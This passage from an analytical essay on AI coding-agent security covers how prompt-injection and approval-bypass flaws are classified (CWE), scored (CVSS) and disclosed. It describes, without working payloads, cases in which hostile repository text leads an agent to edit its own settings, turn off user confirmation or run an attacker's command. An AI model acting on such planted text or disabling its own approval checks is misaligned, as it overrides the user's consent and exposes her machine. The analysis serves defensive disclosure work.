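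A flaw in an optional mode is not necessarily the user's fault. The allowlist flaw affected people who had chosen to let Cursor run commands automatically, and the Strands attack required a developer to give one agent both tools. But neither group had chosen to let commands or code run without the promised approval.

**Did the prompt describe the action?** A careful reader should be able to work out from the prompt what will happen if she says yes. This standard judges the prompt, so a CNA can apply it without deciding whether the user was paying attention. Cursor's git prompt failed even though it displayed the command correctly, because the command no longer had its usual effect. Copilot's prompt to keep or undo an edit failed because it appeared after the harness had saved the file. Anthropic's old trust question came closer to passing, since a cautious developer might have guessed that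 trust included running files. The description of Run Everything clearly passes.

A supplier that wants to rely on a user's choice to turn on automatic approval needs to know that she made it. The settings could be identical if a stranger's text had led the agent to make the change, as happened in the Copilot attack. AWS's repair to Strands makes this easy to determine, because only the operator can now set the option that skips approval. If an agent can write to its own settings file, the supplier would need a log of who made each change.

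### The readme case with more and less permission

We can test these questions on the case of the developer who downloaded a repository. In each version below, a stranger's repository leads to the same command running on her machine.

Suppose she has opened the folder and is still reading the trust dialog when the harness runs a start-up command from the project's settings. She might still say no. This is a vulnerability for the same reason as the Yarn flaw.

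Now suppose she trusts the folder, and the harness is meant to ask her before any change to the settings file. Text in the readme leads the agent to add an option that turns off that confirmation. She has given more permission than before, but the answer is the same, because by trusting the folder, she did not agree to give up the later confirmation.

In the original version, the harness comes with no such promise. The supplier has a better argument here, but the Copilot and Kiro decisions both support assigning an ID.

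The classification is less clear once the user puts the project's test command on an allowlist. If the readme leads the agent to change an environment variable without asking, and the test command then starts the attacker's program, the case matches CVE-2026-22708. The readme could instead tell the agent to add code to a test file. The agent routinely edits test files with her permission, and everyone knows that running tests means running the code in them.

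A supplier could reasonably refuse an ID for the edited test, because her permission covered both steps and no check failed. She might still object that she never expected a stranger to decide what her tests did. Running tests in a sandbox would be a sensible design improvement that reduces this risk, but it would be hard to call the lack of one a broken promise unless the supplier had advertised a sandbox.

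If the harness requires her approval for the edit to the settings file, the answer depends on whether the prompt shows the command or only the file's name. The same is true for the coding tools that OX Security tested.

A trust dialog can rarely show the command, because the user answers it before the agent has proposed anything. It could still warn her that opening the folder will run commands from its settings, including any that the agent adds later. With that warning, the supplier's defence is fairly strong. If the dialog only asks whether she trusts the folder, it resembles the one whose wording Anthropic decided to change.

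Finally, suppose she turned on automatic approval for everything several weeks ago, after reading a clear warning. The readme attack then succeeds without exposing a vulnerability in the product. It would expose one if she had turned on automatic approval only for file edits and, according to the manual, settings files would still need her consent. It would also expose one if an earlier hostile file had gotten the agent to turn on automatic approval, even though her settings would look the same as if she had done it herself.

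## Which weakness and how severe

When a CNA accepts a flaw like the one in the readme case, it must still choose a CWE label, which names the type of mistake, and usually a CVSS score for severity. This means deciding whether the mistake was in the prompt or the harness, and whether the developer's click makes the flaw less severe. The same arguments about where the flaw lies and what the user allowed therefore come up again.

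### CWE-1427 and injected prompts

The obvious label is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The copy of the entry published by CIRCL, a Luxembourg incident-response centre, defines it as building prompts from outside data in a way that stops the model from distinguishing a user's input from the developer's directives. It is a subtype of CWE-77, command injection, in which outside input alters a command that a program is about to run. The catalogue therefore classifies this confusion as a type of flaw, as Miessler does.

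"Neutralization" normally means making special characters harmless, as when a program escapes a quotation mark before putting it into a database command. Prompts have no fixed set of dangerous characters, because an ordinary sentence can be an instruction. CIRCL nevertheless lists sanitising input as a highly effective repair, and separating the parts of a prompt more clearly as a moderately effective one. The rating for sanitising is hard to reconcile with the tests in which adaptive attackers got past nearly every filter. Until MITRE revised the entry's examples in October 2026, one of them showed a joke-telling agent that leaked a secret, and the repair was to instruct the agent not to reveal it. Researchers who persistently attacked defences of that kind eventually broke all of them.

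According to the entry, a different label may be needed when a product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". The readme case is of this kind, so CWE-1427 fits it less clearly than its name suggests.

Analysts have used the label sparingly. In November 2026, CIRCL listed 29 CVE records with it. The newest record is for OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant would reveal its hidden instructions to a logged-in user. Microsoft reportedly rejected a similar finding about Copilot.

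Another of the 29 concerns the open-source coding agent DeepSeek-Reasonix. VulDB, the CNA that assigned the ID, placed the flaw in a function that finds documents for the agent's memory. VulDB also gave the flaw a second label, CWE-349, for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. The pairing makes sense because CWE-349 covers the misplaced trust in a source that the warning in CWE-1427 describes.

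### Labels for the harness

MITRE's *CWE-1426* discourages analysts from using this category for real vulnerabilities, partly because they often misread it. Someone who agrees with Thacker might still prefer it, since it covers products that don't adequately check a model's output. *CWE-1426* describes prompt injection as an attack that works against many weaknesses, and tells analysts to look for a better-known root cause. It recommends command injection for most cases, or CWE-78 if the attacker's text reaches an operating system command.

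MITRE published this advice in July 2024, before CWE-1427 existed. The entry's notes compare many prompt injections to second-order SQL injection, in which a program stores hostile text and later puts it into a command because it treats anything from its own database as safe. In an agent, the model's output takes the place of the stored text, and it is no more trustworthy to the harness than the readme.

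CWE-862 covers a missing authorization check, and CWE-863 covers an incorrect one. Cursor did not ask for approval before its agent created a settings file, which fits CWE-862. It later failed to recognise protected files when their names were capitalised differently, which fits CWE-863. A developer can infer from either label that the harness needs a repair, but not whether it should have asked a person for approval.

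Version 5.0 of the CWE list, released on 28 October 2026, fills that gap. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports 16 new weaknesses, for a total of 956. An April release had grouped the AI-related entries but added none. The clearest change for agents is the rewrite of an entry from 2006.

MITRE's *CWE-356* is now titled "Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action" and covers products that don't properly consult a human before a security-critical action. Its parent is now CWE-285, improper authorization. Its new examples include a coding agent that ran Yarn plugins before asking the user, and an agent-based editor that could rewrite its own MCP settings, with a reference to research on Amazon's Kiro. GCVE's *Product UI does not Warn User of Unsafe Actions*, from a European vulnerability database, preserves the older wording of CWE-356, which covered user interfaces that failed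 to warn people. The parent was then CWE-221, information loss or omission.

The new parent treats a missing approval as a failure to get permission, not just a failure to warn, which helps the researchers who object to vague consent. But the entry also lets a product consult a "proxy" for the user, such as an approval dialog or a policy set in advance. A user who knowingly turned on automatic approval has set such a policy. A supplier could argue that a user who accepted a trust dialog has too, and the dispute would then be whether a general question about a folder counts as consulting the user "properly".

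MITRE links CWE-356 to CWE-451, which covers interfaces that misrepresent critical information. That label suits Cursor's git prompt, which hid the command's real effect.

CWE-441, unintended proxy or intermediary, is the entry for confused deputies. It describes the relationship between the attacker and the agent well, but it is too general for a developer to work out what to repair.

### Labelling the readme case

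An analyst could defend any of three labels for the readme case.

| Label | Reason to choose it | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427, improper neutralisation of prompt input | The model treated a stranger's sentence as an instruction | Mark or filter outside text, or retrain the model |
| CWE-78, operating system command injection | The stranger's text became a command that the harness ran | Restrict which start-up commands the harness accepts |
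| CWE-356, missing user interaction | The harness let the agent change a sensitive file without asking | Require approval that shows the command before the edit takes effect |

CWE-356 fits best because the repair it suggests resembles the one Amazon made to Kiro, and an engineer can test that repair without involving the model. CWE-78 fits less well because command injection usually means that outside input alters a command the developer intended to run, whereas in the readme case the attacker supplied the whole command. CWE-1427 accurately describes how the attack starts, but a developer who followed it alone might add a filter and leave the settings file unprotected. A record can carry more than one label, so a CNA could also list CWE-1427.

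Analysts don't label even conventional flaws consistently. Three Claude Code flaws from 2025 each let a command get past a safety check because the command was parsed incorrectly. The record for CVE-2025-66032 uses CWE-77, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) uses CWE-94 (code injection), and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025) uses CWE-78. All three labels are defensible, but someone counting labels to find recurring mistakes would miss that Anthropic's developers might reasonably treat these as one type of flaw.

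### What a click does to a CVSS score

A CVSS base score combines how easy an attack is with how much harm it does. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, maintains CVSS, and versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in use.

Suppose an analyst scores the readme flaw in the way that others have scored flaws in Claude Code. The attack arrives over a network, needs no special conditions and requires no account on the developer's machine. The attacker's program runs with all her rights, so the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high. Version 3.1 then calculates two parts:

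- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.87
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U

The first three decimals in the exploitability formula represent the network route, the low complexity and the lack of required privileges. U is 0.85 if only the attacker has to act and 0.62 if another person must act too. Exploitability is therefore 3.89 without user interaction and 2.84 with it. The base score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place, which gives 9.8 without interaction and 8.8 with it.

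Version 4.0 replaces this formula with a set of predetermined scores based on experts' comparisons, plus small adjustments. It also divides user interaction into passive, which is ordinary use such as opening a page that contains the attack, and active, which is a deliberate step such as accepting a security warning. The table gives the scores for the same flaw, assuming it doesn't affect other systems.

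| Version | No user interaction | Passive interaction | Active interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| CVSS 4.0 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 8.6 |

An approval click would normally count as active user interaction. It lowers the flaw's score by a full point under version 3.1 and by 0.7 under version 4.0. In both versions, the rating drops from critical, which begins at 9.0, to high. That could delay an update at a company that sets shorter deadlines for critical flaws.

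CVSS therefore treats a click as something that makes an attack harder, not as proof that there is no vulnerability. Otherwise, it would have no reason to include a value for people who accept warnings. A supplier can still argue that the user gave informed permission, because the CNA must decide whether a flaw exists before anyone scores it. If the supplier accepts that the flaw exists, its prompt can still lower the score.

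That credit doesn't depend on how good the prompt is, because a prompt that names the program and one that names only a file both count as active interaction.

### Whose privileges, and which systems

"Privileges required" refers to the privileges the attacker needs before the attack. The stranger who wrote the readme needs none. If only colleagues with write access to a private repository could plant the instruction, the requirement would be low, and the version 3.1 score with user interaction would fall from 8.8 to 8.0. The developer's rights affect the impact rather than this metric, because the attacker's program inherits them.

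For the same reason, it is easy to count the permission the user gave the agent in the wrong part of the severity score. Letting the agent use her whole account should raise the impact rating, but it does not mean the attacker needed access to that account to start the attack.

Version 3.1 also has a property called scope, which is rated as changed when the harm reaches something that a different security authority controls. An attack that escapes a sandbox can qualify. A changed scope would raise the readme score from 8.8 to 9.6 with user interaction, and from 9.8 to 10.0 without it.

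Version 4.0 replaces scope, which analysts often disagreed about, with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems. This suits agents, which often hold credentials for email, cloud accounts or code repositories. If the readme attack also gave the attacker full control of other systems, its version 4.0 score with passive interaction would rise from 8.7 to 9.4. Counting harm to other systems can therefore cancel the whole reduction for user interaction.

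Google's score of 10.0 for the Gemini CLI flaws must include effects beyond the vulnerable component, because no flaw can score 10.0 without them in either CVSS version. Scope may also explain much of the disagreement over EchoLeak, which Microsoft scored at 9.3 and NVD at 7.5. Under version 3.1, an attack scores 7.5 if it exposes data without user interaction, changes nothing and stays within one component.

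### The two scores for CVE-2025-66032

CVE-2025-66032 shows how much a severity score can depend on user interaction. Claude Code misread certain shell commands as read-only, so an attacker could bypass the check and run code. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-66032 (GCVE-0-2025-66032)* (2025) gives GitHub's score as 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 and NVD's as 9.8 under CVSS 3.1. Both organisations rated the flaw as exploitable over a network, with low attack complexity, no privileges required and high impact on the product. They differed on user interaction, which GitHub rated as passive and NVD as none.

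Most of the gap comes from the disagreement over whether a user must take part, and little of it from the difference between the CVSS versions. If NVD had decided that a user must take part, its score would have been 8.8, only 0.1 above GitHub's. GitHub's score would have been 9.3 if it had decided that no user had to, and both ratings would then have been critical.

The record doesn't make clear whether GitHub or NVD was right. According to the record, an attacker needs a way to add untrusted content to what Claude Code reads, but it doesn't specify who brings the content in. GitHub's choice is better for a developer who asks Claude Code to work on a stranger's project, because the attack depends on her ordinary use of the product. In an automated workflow that reads every new bug report, the attacker's text arrives without anyone's help, so NVD's choice is reasonable.

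However, NVD's choice may not reflect such a careful reading. Under version 3.1, a flaw that needs user interaction can't score above 9.6, so a score of 9.8 assumes that none is needed. INCIBE also lists 9.8 for the two other parsing errors. CVE-2025-65099, the Yarn flaw, has a version 3 score of 9.8 too, which is hard to defend because the flaw's description says that a user had to start Claude Code in an untrusted directory. Its version 4.0 score is 7.7, perhaps because version 4.0 can account separately for conditions such as having the right version of Yarn.

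Impact ratings can affect a score more than the choice about user interaction. VulDB's record for DeepSeek-Reasonix lists user interaction as required under CVSS 3.1 and rates all three impacts as low, for a score of 6.3. With high impacts, the same attack would score 8.8. The record links to a write-up whose file name mentions command execution, which usually justifies high impacts. If the attack gave a stranger the developer's full rights, the low impact ratings lowered the score by 2.5 points, much more than the user interaction requirement did.

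A customer who compares the 9.8 for a flaw in Claude Code with the 6.3 for one in DeepSeek-Reasonix may mostly be seeing differences in how analysts score. Second opinions like NVD's will also become rarer because NIST no longer routinely rescores flaws.

### What the score leaves out

CVSS measures severity, not the chance that anyone will carry out the attack, so customers also need information about how likely an attack is. EPSS, a forecasting system, estimates the chance that a vulnerability will be exploited within 30 days. Its estimate for CVE-2025-66032 on 3 October 2026 was about 0.7%, near the middle of all scored vulnerabilities, according to CIRCL. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, judged that the flaw could give an attacker total control but that the attack would not be easy to automate.

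Both versions of CVSS also lack a metric for an injection's success rate. Version 3.1 rates an attack's complexity as low if the attacker can expect repeatable success. If the readme works in 20 sessions out of 100, an analyst could reasonably rate the complexity as high, even though the attacker doesn't have to do anything difficult. That would lower the score from 8.8 to 7.5.

CVSS version 4.0 handles unreliable attacks a little better. It separates the effort of evading defences from other conditions the attack needs, such as winning a race between two events, which may take several attempts. An unreliable injection resembles a condition of this kind. However, version 4.0 still records only whether such conditions are present, so the score can't distinguish an attack that works half the time from one that works once in 200 attempts.

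Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that flaws in machine-learning models, unlike those in ordinary software, must meet thresholds of statistical validity. That is a sensible requirement for evidence, but a poor reason to include an attack's success rate in its severity score. The success rate can change whenever the supplier changes the model, while the harm from a successful attack stays the same, so an advisory could state the rate separately.

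An agent's tools also make severity hard to score. The same misleading email might do nothing to an assistant that can only summarise messages, but cause one that can send them to leak the whole inbox. A supplier has to publish a single base score for customers who have connected very different tools. CVSS lets customers adjust the score for their own environment, but they can do that properly only if they know which tools each agent can use.

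CVSS also takes little account of lasting memory. Some agents keep notes that they read in later sessions. If an attacker gets an instruction into those notes, deleting the original readme won't stop the attack. The analyst can count the altered notes as harm to integrity, but the score is the same whether the effect lasts for a minute or a year. Version 4.0 has an optional "Recovery" field for how a system recovers from an attack, but it does not affect the score, and CIRCL's copy of the record for CVE-2025-66032 shows it as undefined.

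### Severity schemes for AI

OWASP has tried to add some of these properties in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). A 2025 draft rated an agent on ten features, including its autonomy, tools, memory and unpredictability. Each feature scored 0, 0.5 or 1, for a maximum total of 10. The draft averaged this total with the flaw's CVSS score, then multiplied the result by a factor for the current threat.

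Averaging can make a flaw look less serious after the analyst has taken the agent's extra dangers into account. If the readme flaw has a CVSS score of 8.7 and the coding agent gets 6 points for its features, the average is 7.35. An agent's features raise the score only if their total is higher than the flaw's CVSS score.

Those features also describe the agent rather than the flaw, so two flaws in the same agent would usually get the same total, even if only one gave an attacker access to the agent's memory. The list is more useful to a company comparing agents before buying one than to a security team deciding which flaw to fix first. Rating an agent as unpredictable is also no substitute for reporting how often a particular attack worked.

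Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems is simpler. It rates prompt injection mainly by what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. An attack that steals another user's data or acts with that user's privileges is generally rated critical if it needs no click, and important, one level lower, if it does. A manipulated answer that affects only the person who wrote the prompt is rated much less severe.

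The result is easier to explain than an average of ten features, and it keeps attention on the harm. But like CVSS, the scheme doesn't distinguish between kinds of clicks. It treats a victim who opens an ordinary link the same as a developer who approves a named program, although only the developer had a fair chance to refuse. Microsoft doesn't seem to apply the scheme mechanically, since it gave SearchLeak its highest severity rating even though the victim had to click a link.

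## How and when such flaws should be disclosed

Customers can't use a severity score until somebody publishes the flaw, and under coordinated disclosure the researcher normally waits to publish until the supplier has had time to fix it. This assumes that one identifiable supplier is responsible for the flaw and can repair it. It also assumes that secrecy protects users in the meantime, because attackers don't yet know about the flaw.

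Even ordinary software doesn't fit these assumptions well. Anthropic (2026) uses Claude to find flaws in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. But each of those flaws at least had a project responsible for it and could be patched.

An agent's model, harness and connected tools may come from three companies, and a fourth may have set the agent up. If the flaw is that the model follows instructions in untrusted content, none of them has a complete fix. Keeping the flaw secret also achieves less, because attacks are written in ordinary language and an attacker can write one in an afternoon. If the flaw is that the harness skips an approval prompt, the usual assumptions about disclosure hold fairly well.

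### Bargury's objection to private reports

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, argues that suppliers are wrong to ask researchers to report every successful prompt injection privately (*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, mbgsec blog, 2025). He says that blocking one hostile text protects hardly anybody, because another will work, often on the same day, and that calling the problem fixed then makes defenders less careful.

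Bargury calls the underlying risk a design choice. Every supplier has traded some safety for power, and customers deserve to know how much. He ranks OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use, which can act very freely, among the most powerful products. Assistants that browse the web in more limited ways rank as less powerful, and each has its own imperfect defence. A successful injection shows customers the practical effect of a supplier's trade-off, so keeping it private deprives them of the evidence they need to decide whether to use the product.

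Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a feature that people want. Google would rather protect such a feature against large-scale misuse than switch it off.

Bargury proposes treating injections like malware instead. When defenders find a virus, they share its hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the file, as soon as they can. They don't report each new virus to Microsoft or Apple as an operating system vulnerability, and they don't claim to have fixed malware because one hash is on a blocklist.

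The comparison helps explain what "fixed" means, but is less helpful for deciding what to share. Publishing a malicious file's hash helps defenders recognise the file without giving attackers anything they can use. Publishing a working injection gives them the attack itself, and publishing only its hash would help defenders little, because changing one word of the injection changes the hash. Researchers can usually show the danger without publishing the injection's text by describing what the agent read, what it did and which permissions it had.

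Bargury's position is still compatible with private reports of most of the harness flaws that Thacker cares about, because he accepts that suppliers can make risky choices without realising it and wants disclosures to address the agent's architecture rather than a particular prompt.

### When secrecy protects users

The case for private reporting is strongest when the supplier can fix the flaw and users can't. After Pillar Security reported the flaw in Cursor's allowlist, the fix took five months. Publishing the details immediately would have given attackers a method that worked on everyone until the update arrived. Developers could not have added the missing check themselves. They could have stopped using Cursor on other people's code, but few would have heard the warning and fewer would have followed it.

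Five months is a long time to leave customers without telling them about a flaw. However, Cursor warned them in the meantime that the allowlist was not a security control. The warning gave customers some of the information Bargury wants them to have, namely that they shouldn't rely on the feature, without showing attackers how to get around it.

Researchers could disclose a flaw in two stages. Suppose a readme can make an agent write start-up commands into a settings file without asking the user. Researchers could say immediately that the agent sometimes follows instructions in project files, since any competent attacker already assumes this. They should tell the supplier first that the agent can write those commands, and give a date for publication. If the supplier can't fix the flaw by then, it can still warn users to avoid unfamiliar repositories or to switch off automatic edits.

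The disclosure date matters because secrecy protects users only until someone else finds the same flaw, and the researcher can't know when that will happen. Anthropic's thousands of disclosures suggest that a capable model can now find ordinary bugs quickly. Attackers with similar models can look for bugs in harnesses too.

### Rehberger's month of AI bugs

Johann Rehberger, whose attack on GitHub Copilot led to CVE-2025-53773, tested on a larger scale what suppliers do with private reports. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) announced that he would publish more than 20 posts that August, mostly about coding agents. He had found vulnerabilities in every coding agent he reviewed and had already reported them all to the suppliers.

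He ended up publishing 29 posts, which Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists by title. Four are about Windsurf. Amp Code, Devin, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer have three each, and OpenHands has two. ChatGPT, Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Manus, Kiro, Cline and an Anthropic MCP server have one each. Another post covers research agents in general, and the last demonstrates an experimental AI virus.

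According to Rehberger, many suppliers fixed their flaws quickly, some within days, but others ignored his reports for months and a few stopped answering. Some flaws were still unfixed when he announced the series. He attributed this partly to uncertainty about how to deal with injection and with tools that run automatically, and he was alarmed that the same suppliers kept adding riskier capabilities.

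His announcement doesn't link these delays to particular companies, so we can't use it to rank them. It is also one researcher's account, although he had little reason to invent the quick fixes. Two of the three titles on Amp Code describe a flaw as fixed. Two of the 29 titles in the series include a CVE ID, for flaws in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Other flaws in the series may have received IDs that he left out of the titles.

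Rehberger wanted publication to pressure suppliers as well as inform users. The series' website, *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), lists exposing unresponsive suppliers among its aims. Willison, who summarised the posts as they appeared, called them a "fantastic and horrifying demonstration" in *The Summer of Johann* (2025). He was struck that the attacks were still so widespread almost three years after people began discussing prompt injection.

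Publicity did not always work. One of the Windsurf posts warned that its MCP integration lacked security controls. The following April, a flaw OX Security found in how Windsurf adds MCP servers received a CVE ID, and Windsurf's security team had not replied to OX either. Rehberger had also published a way to run code through Kiro about six months before Cymulate reported its own. The two Kiro attacks may not have used the same flaw, but potential attackers could already tell from the earlier posts which products to try first.

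Publishing before a fix has that drawback. But when a supplier doesn't respond to reports, further secrecy doesn't help its customers, because no fix is coming. A researcher who has waited several months and sent reminders has done what private reporting reasonably requires.

### What suppliers will pay for

Many researchers report flaws privately because suppliers pay for them through bounty programmes. The rules of these programmes influence what researchers report and when it becomes public. However, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined 264 companies that make AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

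Of the 14 policies that took a position on prompt injection, ten accepted it. Only three policies accepted jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules, and eight excluded them. The most common reasons for excluding AI flaws in general were a lack of demonstrated impact (eight companies) and the view that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five cited attacks that couldn't be reproduced reliably. Only two objected that no patch was possible, although Bargury considers that difficulty decisive.

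Piao and colleagues collected these policies by August 2025, and the largest suppliers have since changed their rules. The table compares the rules that now matter most for agents.

| Supplier | Injection that can earn a payment | Notable exclusions | Proof | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not named, but flaws in its code and infrastructure qualify | Jailbreaks and harmful content; some effects of automatically accepted edits | Steps that reproduce the flaw and a working demonstration | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
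| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive data without approval | Prompt injection and jailbreaks in themselves | One of the listed effects on a victim | After reasonable notice and time for a fix |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Attacks that affect someone other than the attacker, if rated at least moderate | Leaks of hidden instructions; patterns for which it is already investigating a broad mitigation | Works on the latest patched version | Under its separate coordinated disclosure terms |
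| OpenAI | Outside text that hijacks a victim's agent and causes harm or leaks data | Jailbreaks | Works at least 50% of the time | Not covered in the programme's announcement |

Google's AI bug bounty programme evidently pays for the harmful action that a prompt injection causes, not for the injection itself. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme, launched in October 2025, excludes prompt injection. But OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two injections among Google's own examples of bugs that qualify. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Thacker likewise asks researchers to name their reports after the harmful action.

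OpenAI (2026) takes almost the opposite approach. In March it opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability, with third-party prompt injection listed near the top. OpenAI can therefore pay a researcher for hijacking an agent without conceding that the product has a vulnerability, so outsiders can infer little from a payment about whether a CVE ID will follow.

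The announcement also doesn't specify how many attempts the 50% should be measured over, which matters in short tests. In a test of ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of reaching the 50% threshold, and one with a true rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of missing it. The readme attack that worked in 20 sessions out of 100 would normally miss the threshold, whatever harm it did. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that any victim accounts must be test accounts belonging to the researcher, which is a sensible limit.

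Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers up to $30,000 and pays ten times as much for a complete report as for an incomplete one. It excludes hidden instructions, which helps explain why Microsoft might have rejected some of John Russell's Copilot findings. A Microsoft programme for participants in a hacking event in early 2026 also excluded problems that the company could fix by changing only the documentation. Anthropic offers $100 for reports of such problems. The sum is small, but by offering it Anthropic recognises that a clearer warning can improve security.

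Anthropic's policy of May 2026 deals with permission most directly. It notes that if the user has turned on automatic acceptance of edits, Claude Code can change any file in the current folder, and other software may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user responsible for this and does not consider it a vulnerability in Claude Code. The exclusion covers attacks like Pillar's, in which a trusted program outside the sandbox runs what the agent wrote. It fits the readme case less well, because there the harness itself runs the command.

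Researchers who want to be paid have to accept some control over publication. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, which predates the current programme, requires researchers to allow time for a fix if they want payment, but adds the slogan "we buy bugs, not silence". Anthropic also supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until it has given written permission. Its own text sets no deadline for that permission, although it refers researchers to the guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the programme. A fixed date would protect researchers better, since in Rehberger's experience some suppliers stop replying.

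### Paying for each bypass

Meged received bounties for all three of his successful attacks on Anthropic's GitHub workflow. He told Help Net Security that Anthropic was right to pay and had treated his team well, and that its fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy. Each fix closed the hole he had reported, and the attacks became harder to detect with each round.

Meged objects that a supplier paying a bounty for each finding is treating it as an isolated bug. In his view, when the same researcher repeatedly gets past the same part of the design, paying for each bypass suggests that the supplier considers the matter closed, even though the exposure remains. Meged could also see from each patch where Anthropic had moved the line between safe and unsafe, and therefore where to look next. He preferred Google's heading for its Gemini CLI changes, "Update to the Trust Model", because customers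 could tell from it that the design had changed.

Anthropic and Microsoft have both adopted rules that partly address this criticism. Anthropic says it is working on a more comprehensive fix for attacks that bypass the prompt Claude Code shows before running commands. It still accepts reports of these attacks, but will probably close them as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Microsoft has a similar rule that excludes patterns it is already mitigating broadly.

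Closing new reports as duplicates of a known design flaw shows outsiders that the supplier knows about the flaw, which a series of small payments does not. But it also removes the reward for finding out how serious the flaw is, and the supplier can say a repair is under way for as long as it likes. Unless the supplier says which bugs the repair will cover and when it will arrive, researchers will suspect it of carelessly closing reports as duplicates, as Thacker complained. Once the repair is ready, the closed reports would make a good set of tests for it.

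### Shared flaws, refusals and quiet fixes

Coordinated disclosure is hardest to organise when one method works on several suppliers' products. For example, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Aonan Guan used one prompt injection method to steal keys and tokens from Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three read material from GitHub that outsiders can write.

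Until May, when it merged its reporting programmes, Anthropic (2026) advised researchers to send a separate report to each affected company. Separate reports reach the people who can fix the flaw, but they leave the researcher to coordinate competitors who may disagree about whether it is a flaw. If attackers study patches as Meged did, the first supplier's patch may also show them how to attack the others. Piao and colleagues cite calls for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers and a way to relay a report along the supply chain. A relay would have helped Guan, and also Adversa AI, which gave up on disclosing its TrustFall findings one supplier at a time.

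GitHub paid Guan $500, Anthropic paid him $100, and Google paid him an amount that is not public. Anthropic's current policy offers $100 for reports that lead to changes in documentation, so the company may have viewed his finding as one of these. None of the three suppliers published an advisory or assigned a CVE ID, and people running older versions were not warned that they were at risk.

Fixing a flaw without disclosing it does less harm in a fully hosted service, because the supplier can update every customer at once. But customers may still want to check whether the agent leaked anything before the fix, and they need to know about the attack to do that. Once the fix is in place everywhere, secrecy protects the supplier's reputation much more than it protects users. Microsoft published its EchoLeak advisory even though it had already deployed the fix and customers had nothing to install.

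A supplier's refusal to fix a reported flaw should also end the period of secrecy. If the supplier replies that the product works as intended, it has no fix to prepare and can't easily argue that describing the intended behaviour is dangerous. Anthropic was consistent when it declined OX Security's findings on MCP and did not object to publication. Publication can also correct a mistaken refusal, as when AWS closed Cymulate's report on Kiro and repaired the product only after the findings were published. It also lets the researcher use the faster CVE procedure for public flaws, which has a 72-hour limit.

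Suppliers sometimes change their minds about whether a whole category of flaw is reportable. Rehberger later found that hostile text could make Claude's Code Interpreter send a user's private data to the attacker's own Anthropic account. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Anthropic now treats such vulnerabilities as reportable, which implies that it had not always done so. A researcher whose report was refused under the old rule would have had good reason to resubmit it.

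### Reporting duties in the European Union

Suppliers can no longer always decide for themselves whether to disclose a flaw. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software, has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. They must send an early warning to a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. They must also inform affected users.

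The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" describes a model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions fairly well, so the definition is broad enough to fit Miessler's view. It contains no exception for behaviour the supplier intended.

The duty to report is narrower and applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system "without permission of the system owner". A researcher's demonstration isn't enough. The duty would not have covered EchoLeak, for which Microsoft knew of no real attacks, or most of the other cases that researchers have published.

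If someone used the readme attack for real, it seems this would count as exploitation without permission. The supplier might point out that the developer had trusted the folder, but the wording concerns permission for the exploitation, and she never permitted the attacker to run a program on her machine. The duty is too new for regulators or courts to have tested this reading on agents. The Act may also not cover an agent available only as a website, because it covers remote processing mainly when a product depends on it.

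The Act's other main duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will need a coordinated disclosure policy, and they will have to publish information about a vulnerability once they have released a security update for it, though they may delay this briefly while users install the update. For products the Act covers, this should make quiet fixes like the three in Guan's case harder to defend. A supplier could still argue that it had improved a feature and that there was no vulnerability to publish.

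## What the disagreement does to vulnerability databases

If a supplier decides that a change improved a feature rather than fixed a vulnerability, a company's IT staff usually don't hear about it, because their scanners look for published records. Suppose the developer in the readme case works for a company that scans its machines every night. Staff there use Claude Code and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and somebody has installed MoviePilot, an open-source program that uses an agent to help manage a film collection. The scan treats five known flaws very differently.

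| Flaw | Identifier | What the scan reports |
|---|---|---|
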